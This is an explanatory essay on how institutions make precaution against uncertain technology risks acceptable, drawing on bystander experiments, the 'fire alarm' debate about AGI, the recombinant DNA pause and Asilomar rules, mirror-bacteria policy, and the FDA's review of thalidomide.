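# How institutions make it acceptable to act on uncertain technology risks, from recombinant DNA to advanced AI

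## Why acting on an uncertain risk is costly, and what an institution can change

A precautionary action is a burdensome step that a person or organisation takes against a possible harm before anyone has proven the harm. Examples include pausing an experiment, reporting a fault, refusing to approve a design and holding back a product. Such steps are often needed with new technologies because proof of danger tends to arrive late, sometimes only with an accident. If the danger never appears, whoever acted may lose reputation, a job, money or market share. Together, these losses make up the false-alarm penalty. Whoever ignores a danger that turns out to be real may instead face a penalty for inaction, such as liability, loss of a licence or public blame. Regulators, courts, professional bodies and scientific panels can raise or lower both penalties, and companies can do so to some extent through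 their own rules.

### The smoke-filled room

The false-alarm penalty can stop people from acting even when they risk only embarrassment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) piped white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, and others were in groups of three in which nobody knew about the smoke beforehand. In a third version, one student sat with two actors who had been told to show no concern.

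Among the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with the two actors. In the groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). If each person had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored the others, the chance that none of the three would report it would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so more than 98% of the groups should have produced a report. Of the 24 people in these groups, one reported the smoke in the first four minutes and three did so at any point, although it grew thick enough to make people cough.

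The usual explanation is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own doubts and mistake other people's calm for confidence. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, applies the term to this experiment. Each person assumes the others know something and looks to them for information, while the others do the same.

The explanation leaves open whether people suspect a fire but are ashamed to look frightened, or whether the calm faces around them change what they think the smoke is. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second possibility. The students who had stayed put said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. They took the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied that the others in the room had influenced them. Shame also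 does not easily explain the results of an earlier experiment by the same psychologists. Participants who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they believed that four others could hear it too, even though none of those others could see what they did.

Making caution more socially acceptable helps people who are worried but embarrassed to act. It does little for people who have talked themselves out of the worry, because they need someone to explain what the warning signs mean.

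### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, used the experiment in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of human mental work. Most fire alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people who would sit through the smoke leave when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky concluded that the alarm's main function is to create common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. People can then leave without embarrassment. In his view, people who hesitate when they see smoke tell themselves they doubt there is a fire, but they are mostly worried about what the others think.

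He argued that AI will never have such a bell, because every sign of approaching AGI will be open to dispute. When a machine does something that seemed to require real intelligence, critics can reply that the task was easier than everyone had thought. They are sometimes right. Yudkowsky himself thought Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Anyone who plans to act only once the danger is obvious to everyone will therefore wait too long.

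As a test, he asked such people to imagine that everyone on Earth put the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50% and agreed that a certain policy was the proper response to those odds. If they would then find the policy much easier to support, even though the odds were the same as before, uncertainty about the odds was not what had been holding them back.

Katja Grace (2021), who has run surveys of AI researchers, agreed with about half of this but rejected the part about alarms. She pointed out that people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the participants who sat with actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and some grew more and more nervous. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some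 diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals before leaving. This evidence is loose, because the professor who appears in the rerun told Grace that it was a real experiment but that his team never wrote it up, and she was unsure how accurate the restaurant story is.

Her logical objection, that common knowledge is fragile, is stronger. If people know that others sometimes sit through alarms, nobody who hears one can be certain that leaving will look sensible, and the theory depends on that certainty.

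Grace thought that groups mostly get out of the building by small steps. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each remark risks only a little embarrassment and makes the next one less embarrassing, until the group settles on concern or drops the matter. She thought whole societies behave similarly, and named climate change and Covid as dangers that caused plenty of alarm without any single moment that made alarm respectable. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not work as the kind of signal the theory would suggest, since Japan had not surrendered when the second bomb fell on Nagasaki three days later.

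Grace said she knew some of these cases only slightly, and they support less than she wanted them to. They show that concern grew, but not that it grew in time. Covid is as good an example of late action as of early worry. She conceded that the step-by-step process does not look obviously adequate, and that she suspected the coordinated response to AI would come too late. So her view is closer to Yudkowsky's than it first appears, since neither expects events to provide an alarm. Yudkowsky advises individuals to act even if they are embarrassed, whereas Grace wanted to repair the social process that makes people embarrassed.

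Her most useful observation for that purpose is that people design both fire alarms and the response to them. Somebody chose how much smoke should trip the detector, made the noise unbearable and wrote the rule that everyone must go outside. Students who leave a dormitory when the alarm sounds at night are mostly obeying the university, and would have to answer to its staff if they stayed in bed. If AI has no such alarm, that is partly because nobody with authority has set one up.

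### What an institution can supply

Grace listed sixteen ways to free people from the pressure of being watched. She offered them as untested ideas that might work. Several concern personal manners, but an institution is well placed to provide five of them.

A rule written in advance moves the decision away from the people under pressure. A dean who requires everyone to leave when the bell rings writes that rule in an office, months before any fire, and nobody thinks the dean a coward for it. Students who later leave are only following the rule. An authority can also settle how much caution is enough when the evidence leaves that open. Ten people may agree that there is smoke while one wants to look round and another wants to jump out of the window, and each can still find the other ridiculous. A rule that everyone must go to the car park ends the discussion. The drawback is reduced accuracy.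 As Grace noted, a dormitory alarm is no better than the residents at judging whether there is a fire, and it will empty the building for burnt toast.

Rules also need someone to apply them, and she gave fire wardens as an example. In the film where people sat waiting through the alarm, they moved very quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. For AI, she imagined an employee who oversees safety analyses of a company's projects and has the authority to tell people to stop work on one. The arrangement depends heavily on that authority being real, because a warden whose manager can overrule or dismiss him spares his colleagues embarrassment only by taking it on himself and risking his job.

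Evidence that a person can cite also makes it easier to act. Someone who thinks the air smells odd has only her own nose to rely on, and her friends may doubt it. If a detector goes off, she can get up and look around without inviting doubts about her judgement. Grace compared this to hiring a famous consulting firm, a choice that is easy to defend afterwards whether or not it was a good one. Surveys of AI researchers about extreme risks can provide this kind of evidence. Citable evidence works by degrees, so it can help one worried person in one meeting without a major public event. Grace illustrated its limits with a hypochondriac who buys a pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) to convince his friends and finds that they now doubt the oximeter.

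A prior commitment gives one actor a reason to act, as the dean's rule does for a whole dormitory. Someone who says "I'm not worried about this smoke, but if the alarm goes I'll step outside" shows little fear when he says it, and later he can leave because he said he would. AI companies make the same kind of promise when they set danger thresholds in advance. This approach is weak because whoever makes the promise can usually withdraw it. Grace doubted that commitment explains much of how fire alarms work, though she thought stating a trigger early at least helps people notice when their standards are slipping.

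The last device is to give people a reason to act other than fear. If a frail mother insists on going outside at the first whiff of smoke, her son can take her out as a matter of family duty. The host of a crowded party during the pandemic could put the drinks in the garden, so that nervous guests had another reason to go outside. For a company, a fine or a customer's contract can provide that reason. A manager can then delay a launch because the contract requires another test, without revealing whether he is nervous.

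Grace also sketched how one might combine such parts into an alarm for AI. Some measure of risk would trigger a public alert and a call for specific parties to take specific precautions, and those parties would have accepted the alarm's authority beforehand. She added that the measure need not be accurate at all, which makes sense only if taking precautions at random times is better than consistently neglecting the risk.

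### Whether groups are too calm in the first place

Grace was not sure that the group is the one making the mistake. The smoke experiment shows that groups and individuals behave differently, but not which of them is wrong. Three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more information between them than one person does, so it may be right for them to stay seated, and there was in fact no fire. Psychologists cannot put people in real danger, so anyone who concludes that a group underreacted must assume that the experimenters fooled it completely. Grace also noticed that much of what she felt in such situations had nothing to do with fear. Wearing a cape in public or being the first to get up and dance is hard in a similar way. Perhaps people who know that others are watching avoid doing anything unusual, including showing caution. And once a worry has its own group of supporters,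 they win each other's approval by voicing it loudly.

Later research on bystanders gives her doubt some support. Stalder reexamined a 1981 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones, and separated the question of whether each bystander becomes less likely to help when others are present from the question of whether the victim gets help from anyone. In experiments that restricted communication among the bystanders, victims were significantly more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* reports that in 2019 Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard and her colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 disputes in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. They found that bystanders stepped in almost every time, and more often when more of them were present.

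People watching a street fight can tell it is a fight, but the groups in the smoke room saw something that might have been steam. They were less likely to respond than people on their own, even by Stalder's more generous measure, which counts a group as responding if anyone in it acts. Uncertain technology risks are more like the smoke than the fight. Grace guessed that the pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger overall than the pressures in favour, with many exceptions. That guess is reasonable, and it implies that an institution pushing everyone towards caution will sometimes push them the wrong way.

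### Four costs, and the meaning of legitimacy

The smoke room is also a simple case because reporting the smoke meant only a moment's awkwardness for the students. An engineer or a company usually has more to lose, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of loss.

The social harm is loss of face before colleagues or the public, as in the experiment. The career harm falls on an employee who holds up a launch and then misses a promotion or loses the job, even though the employer may have gained from the warning. Legal harm arises when precaution itself exposes the actor to a claim or a penalty, as when a company reports a fault and so gives evidence to people who want to sue it. The competitive harm falls on an organisation that waits while a rival sells. It falls behind if the danger turns out not to be real, though the rival may suffer for its haste if it is.

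Most of Grace's devices address the social cost by making precaution legitimate. In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman gave legitimacy its standard definition, as a generalised perception that an actor's conduct is desirable, proper or appropriate within some socially constructed system of norms, values and beliefs. Legitimacy therefore depends on the audiences whose judgement matters to the actor, and an actor has several at once. An engineer who refuses to sign a drawing can seem admirable to her profession and disloyal to her employer.

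Legitimacy therefore removes only some of the drawbacks of acting. It removes embarrassment almost by definition, and it protects a person's career if their boss is among the people who accept the action. Legal consequences remain until a court or legislature accepts it too. Competitive disadvantage is the hardest to remove, since customers can think a delay entirely proper and still buy from a firm that did not delay. To remove that disadvantage, an institution has to influence the firm's rivals as well.

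### A worked example

The arithmetic of these penalties is simple enough to set out in full. The figures here are an illustration and describe no real case.

An actor faces a 10% chance of a harm that would lose it 10 units. A precaution would prevent the harm entirely but uses up 1 unit. If the actor takes the precaution and there was no danger, it also loses 5 units as a false-alarm penalty. The precaution therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit but creates an expected loss of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 units. The actor does nothing, which is the right choice given its own gains and losses.

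If an institution abolishes the false-alarm penalty, the cost of precaution drops to 1, which equals its expected benefit, so the actor is indifferent. If the institution also imposes a penalty of 20 on anyone who ignored a danger that proved real, precaution saves the actor 30 units if the danger is real. Its expected benefit is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, and its cost is still 1.

Let p be the probability of harm, H the harm to the actor, c the price of the precaution, F the penalty for a false alarm and L the penalty for inaction. The precaution is worth taking when p × (H + L) is greater than c + (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds (c + F) / (H + L + F). The last column below shows this threshold.

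| False-alarm penalty | Penalty for inaction | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Precaution pays above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 5.5 | about 17% |
| 0 | 20 | 3 | 1 | about 3% |

Reformers are likely to overlook the third row. While the false-alarm penalty stays in place, a penalty of 20 for inaction is not enough to change this actor's decision. The penalty for inaction would have to exceed 45.

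The calculations also understate the actor's expected cost, because they assume that onlookers can tell a false alarm from a danger that the precaution averted. Often they cannot, because no harm occurs in either case. An actor who gets no credit for averting harm incurs the false-alarm penalty every time, which raises the expected cost in the first row from 5.5 to 6.

The example so far leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the same accident would also cause strangers a loss of 90 units. The total harm to society is then 100, and a precaution that costs 1 is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%. The actor still counts only its own loss of 10, so even with no false-alarm penalty it will not take the precaution when the risk is below 10%. A penalty for inaction of 90, equal to the strangers' loss, lowers its threshold to exactly 1%. The penalty of 20 in the table lowers it only to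 about 3%, which is still too high. A penalty of 990 would lower it to 0.1%, and the actor would then stop work even when doing so costs more than the expected harm it prevents.

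## The recombinant DNA pause and the rules that replaced it

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They could put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Nobody knew whether such bacteria would be dangerous. Within five years a few scientists had put off experiments on their own initiative, the whole field had paused together, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of the research, had written rules for the work.

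### Waiting alone

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The fullest account of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who was director of the NIH when it issued its rules. In June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues, and some felt that nobody should go that far until they knew more. That autumn he postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment. A co-worker left for Michigan the next spring, and the postponement became indefinite.

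Berg was an established professor and could wait without much harm to his career. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, was in a weaker position. He worked on hybrids of SV40 and another virus and was reluctant to share samples unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and agreed to take precautions. After Lewis gave a talk in August 1971, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and head of Cold Spring Harbor, complained that Lewis had not shared the viruses and listed ways of forcing him to. Lewis sent samples the next month. He also pressed his superiors to require a written agreement with every such shipment, and the NIH eventually adopted precautions of this kind. A junior scientist could then ask a famous one for assurances as a matter of procedure, without seeming timid or obstructive.

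Waiting alone also did not stop anyone else from going ahead. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two Californian scientists, had a much easier way of joining DNA. They used an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends where it cuts, and a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, to carry the new genes. Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years before. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His caution had put him at a competitive disadvantage, and the public was about to be exposed to the risk anyway.

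### The letter of 1974

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at a scientific meeting in New Hampshire, although by one account Cohen had made him promise to keep quiet about their current work. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a committee. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg remembered the geneticist Norton Zinder saying there that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

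In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. The eleven signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile experiments.

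A scientist who stopped work after July 1974 had little reason to feel embarrassed, because the signatories included Watson as well as Boyer and Cohen, who had more to gain from continuing than almost anyone. Stopping was also less likely to let a rival get the result first, because rivals had been asked to stop too. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop the experiments of the first type that he already had under way, and a public promise like that makes it easier for other laboratories to wait.

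No one could punish scientists who ignored the letter, but Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed". He did not say how anyone had checked, so the claim perhaps deserves a little caution, but nobody seems to have identified a violator. Compliance was easier because the pause covered only two types of experiment and a meeting to reconsider it was only months away. Some people still resented it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, read a misprinted version in *Nature* that seemed to ban his long-standing research, and wrote to the journal to complain that the statement was pompous.

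### Asilomar

About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the final list of participants. About 90 were American, and the others came from twelve countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

On the second day a working group presented a long scheme for classifying experiments and restricting the riskier ones. Joshua Lederberg, who had discovered mating in bacteria, was gravely concerned that such recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". He had good reason to worry, because a scientific committee can change its mind faster than a legislature can repeal a law. Watson, who had helped to start the pause, called for ending it without adopting the scheme's restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had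 changed in six months. The evidence had changed very little, although Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The discussion moved too fast for people to absorb such points.

Lewis, by contrast, wanted experiments with animal-virus DNA to wait for safer carriers. He was the only member of the virus working group who refused to sign its first report, which would have let most experiments restart under existing safety rules for tumour viruses. A day later the group issued an amended report that came closer to his view.

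Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, offered the meeting a way out of the argument by promoting biological containment, which meant working with bacteria, viruses and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Anyone who wanted to get back to work now had a technical problem to solve. A group of virus specialists worked on it that night and had designed a safer carrier by morning.

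On the last evening, lawyers spoke to the scientists. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained negligence and strict liability and said that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. Even a scientist who thought the hazards were imaginary could now see a penalty for inaction.

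Shortly before the noon deadline on the final day, Berg asked for a show of hands on a provisional statement that work could resume with safeguards but some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against it, including Lederberg, Watson, and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text he had not seen. The next day, the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

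### How the NIH rules worked

The full guidelines came out in mid-1976. They required scientists to match each kind of experiment with a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3, named after K-12). The levels below follow the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

| Level | What the laboratory had to do |
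|---|---|
| P1 | Follow standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Take a few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Keep the whole laboratory under negative air pressure |
| P4 | Use airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | Use standard K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | Use an altered K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
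| EK3 | Confirm the safety of the EK2 organism by feeding it to animals |

The grades made it easier to be cautious. In 1974 a careful scientist's only option was to stop, but by 1976 she could continue behind better barriers, and using a weakened strain might reduce the need for an expensive building. The grades also set how much caution was enough, which is hard for one worried person to decide. Each institution had to set up a committee, later known as a biosafety committee, to check that its laboratories met the required level. The NIH advisory committee interpreted the guidelines and proposed changes as experience accumulated.

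The NIH could withhold support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. This kind of penalty can be much smaller than liability and still change an actor's decision. In the earlier worked example, liability for inaction had to exceed 45 units because it applied only in the 10% of cases where the danger was real. A funder withdraws the grant whenever the actor skips the precaution, whether or not anything goes wrong, so a penalty of just over 4.5 units is enough, provided the funder always finds out. A rival with an NIH grant faces the same penalty, which removes much of the advantage of being less careful.

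The NIH could not impose this penalty on a laboratory that took none of its money. This mattered little in 1976, when the NIH funded the vast majority of the work, but it mattered more once a commercial biotechnology industry grew up. Companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, but they had no NIH grants to lose. The gap has never closed. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes privately funded research as generally outside federal biosafety policy, apart from a programme that controls a list of dangerous organisms and toxins.

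### Cambridge, and the easing of the rules

Asilomar did not settle the matter for people who lived near the laboratories. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of the university's biologists opposed it. In July 1976 the city council voted for a moratorium on the riskier work and referred the question to a review board of residents, who spent several months hearing scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the city made these conditions law. Cambridge is an exception to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators became law.

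The board's verdict was awkward for both camps. Given time and access to experts, residents reached a position close to the NIH's and only somewhat stricter, though many scientists had feared that laypeople would ban what they did not understand.

Meanwhile, experts were growing less worried. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, they concluded that the possibility of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut germ was not a serious hazard. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978. In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health.

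As far as anyone can tell, the alarm was false. Berg did not suffer noticeably for it, since he won a Nobel Prize in 1980. The burden fell mostly on researchers whose experiments landed in a high hazard class. One of the Asilomar proposals, for example, put "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist inserts random fragments of an animal's DNA into bacteria, in the highest class, and few laboratories had that level of containment. Scientists came home from the conference and had to argue with their universities for new facilities. The penalty for a false alarm had shifted from the people who raised it to the field as a whole, and in smaller amounts.

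### Respectable caution or a closed room

Berg thought the process worked because the scientists who most wanted to do the experiments were the ones who called attention to the danger. He believed this won the public's trust, and that the matter was over before a permanent opposition could form. The history supports much of this. Prominent people made it respectable to wait, and the restrictions proved reversible. People who doubt a danger can accept a pause more easily if they expect it to end when the evidence supports them, as this one did.

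The other reading is that the scientists regulated themselves so that nobody else would. Science for the People presented an open letter to the Asilomar meeting, and working geneticists were among those who signed it. The signatories did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and they wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Berg later defended this choice by saying that these lay far in the future. He also wrote that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules "to be set by others", and that one of the benefits was avoiding restrictive national legislation. Berg therefore partly agreed with this reading, which is not held only by hostile critics.

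The two readings are compatible. Sceptics who feared outside control could vote for strict rules without believing in the danger, much as the son in Grace's example can leave a smoky building for the sake of his frail mother. This self-interest probably did more to produce the majority at Asilomar than the evidence did.

Berg's claim about trust is harder to accept. Fredrickson described what came after the conference as half a decade of recriminations and anxiety, with angry town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research through the courts. Inviting reporters did not give the public a part in the decision, and the argument the organisers had kept out of the Asilomar meeting resumed in Cambridge and elsewhere. The harmless outcome is also weak evidence that the procedure was sound. If the experiments were never dangerous, a careless procedure would have ended just as well.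 Participants eager to resume work might have misjudged a real hazard.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists followed a similar path in December 2024, when a group of them warned in *Science* against ever creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. The group, which had 38 members according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning.

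They argue that a mirror bacterium might escape immune systems, many of the viruses that prey on bacteria, and most antibiotics, because all of these depend on the shape of a germ's molecules. It might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, although it would find less food that it could use. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, concedes that much of this is extrapolation, and that nobody could confirm some of it without making the organism.

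As in 1974, some of the scientists who gave the warning had something to lose by it. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* names Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked towards a mirror cell. But they gave up much less than Berg's generation did. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away, so no laboratory was about to lose a race by stopping, and making the organism has little expected benefit beyond the achievement itself.

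Official bodies have since offered some support. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and joined the scientists in calling for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Neither body can enforce its advice, but a researcher who declines to work on a mirror cell can now cite both.

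The United States used the same tool as the NIH had in 1976, control over federal funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms. Agencies have 180 days to publish guidance on applying the policy. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research stays in force until that guidance and the new review procedures are in place. Researchers or institutions that fail to recognise and report prohibited work may lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Any institution that receives federal life-science funding must also look for and report prohibited work that it hosts but others fund. According to another footnote, stopping all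 privately funded work would require further legislation. In most cases, the ban also excludes purely computational research, even when it produces designs for new biological agents.

Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will support. A researcher who cannot tell which studies are acceptable risks losing her grants if she guesses wrong, so she may give up harmless work.

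Scientists disagree about how early in the research towards mirror life a prohibition should start. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but the techniques for making them are also steps towards a mirror cell. The Straits Times commentary, which followed a meeting in Singapore in September 2026, favours closer scrutiny as a project combines more of the capabilities needed to make a mirror cell. Work at the US National Academies suggests a similar approach to synthetic cells in general. Drawing on a recent Academies report, Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that rules tied to named organisms or DNA sequences suit such cells poorly, and that reviewers should look at what a system can do and how people mean to use it.

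The biggest difference from recombinant DNA is that regulators may not be able to learn safely from experience with mirror life. The NIH could loosen its rules because scientists kept doing experiments and nothing went wrong. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, think that approach offers little protection here. According to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of their July 2026 report, there are few reliable early warning signs, and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Although a government can lift a needless ban, it may be unable to recall the organism. There should be time to get the rules right, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts the possible creation of mirror life ten to 30 years away.

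### Asilomar as a model for AI

People worried about AI have copied both the Asilomar meeting and the pause. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at Asilomar and published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Like Berg's committee, the institute wanted to halt one kind of work temporarily while people agreed on safeguards.

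The leading companies did not stop, partly because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the 2023 letter. In 1974, the signatories included the people best placed to do the experiments. A company that paused because of the 2023 letter would have watched others prepare the work it had given up, as Berg did in 1972. Competitors who want to pause together must also consider competition law.

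Berg doubted that his model would work for disputes such as those over stem-cell research and genetically modified crops, which he thought economic self-interest and clashing values had made too bitter for a conference of experts to settle. Disputes over AI also involve plenty of both. Investors and customers fund AI developers, so no public agency can discipline them by withholding a grant. Most frontier AI development is private work, which was only a small gap in the NIH system.

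The comparison is also weak on technical grounds. The 1976 rules kept organisms inside a building and relied on strains that scientists could test for survival outside it. AI companies earn money by letting the public use their systems, and no existing test of an AI model is as simple as counting how many bacteria in 100 million stay alive. K-12 also changed little from year to year, so evidence about its safety accumulated. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and an old model's good safety record may be weak evidence that the new one is safe.

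## Drug approval and the duty to prove safety

The NIH could discipline only the laboratories it funded. A drug regulator has more power over private companies, because they need its permission to sell a new medicine. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its best-known act of caution was withholding approval of thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

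### Approval by default

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide caused a public outcry. The FDA describes the Act as requiring manufacturers to prove that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Companies had to file an application with full reports of their safety tests. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, if they did not show that the drug was safe, or if there was too little information to tell.

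The Act also set a deadline that worked against the agency. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless the government gave written notice postponing it, to the 180th day at the latest. A drug could therefore reach the market because FDA staff had overlooked its application. To prevent this, a reviewer could tell the company in writing that its application was incomplete and list what was missing. The company could then send more material, and the reviewer again had to answer in time.

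### Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960, when it had about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them part-time. Her second application was from Merrell, a Cincinnati company, for thalidomide, a sleeping pill that Europeans had been taking since about 1957. Her supervisors gave it to her because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a beginner. Kelsey later gave the FDA a long account of the case.

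Kelsey and the two colleagues who checked the chemistry and the animal tests all found gaps. Many of the doctors' reports Merrell had submitted were closer to testimonials than studies. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found more gaps. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for some time and developed painful tingling in their arms and feet. She asked for more proof of safety. In May she wrote to Merrell that it had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly. Joseph Murray, the company's representative, thought her letter slightly libellous.

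The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, although it offered to put a warning on the label. Murray argued that so many people had taken the drug that someone would already have noticed any problem. European doctors had noticed more deformed babies but had not yet connected them with the pill. Kelsey recalled that one German investigator, H. Weicker, had asked American medical centres whether they were seeing such cases too, and only a centre in Cincinnati was. Weicker thought thalidomide was on sale all over the United States, so he took the absence of cases elsewhere as a sign that the drug was not the cause.

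Merrell wanted to start selling the drug before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. It was about to miss its second Christmas, and its staff kept telephoning. In September 1961 the company brought its own investigators to a conference. Kelsey remembered it as an ordeal until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and nobody could produce the data. In a memo that she said an experienced bureaucrat would not have written, she later warned her superiors that a reviewer under this much pressure might give in rather than quit.

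On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was taking thalidomide off the market. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to clusters of babies whose hands and feet grew directly from their shoulders and hips. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. That August President Kennedy gave Kelsey, who called the work a team effort, the President's Award for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service. Senator Estes Kefauver was campaigning for a stricter drug law, and the group around him had put her name forward after the year's list was public.

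Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, would have had the same evidence in the summer of 1961 if thalidomide had been harmless. In that case, she would have been a newcomer who made a company miss two Christmas sales seasons because of reports of tingling in the feet. She admitted that the news of birth defects from Germany surprised her, since her objections had rested on missing evidence and not on any sign of deformed babies.

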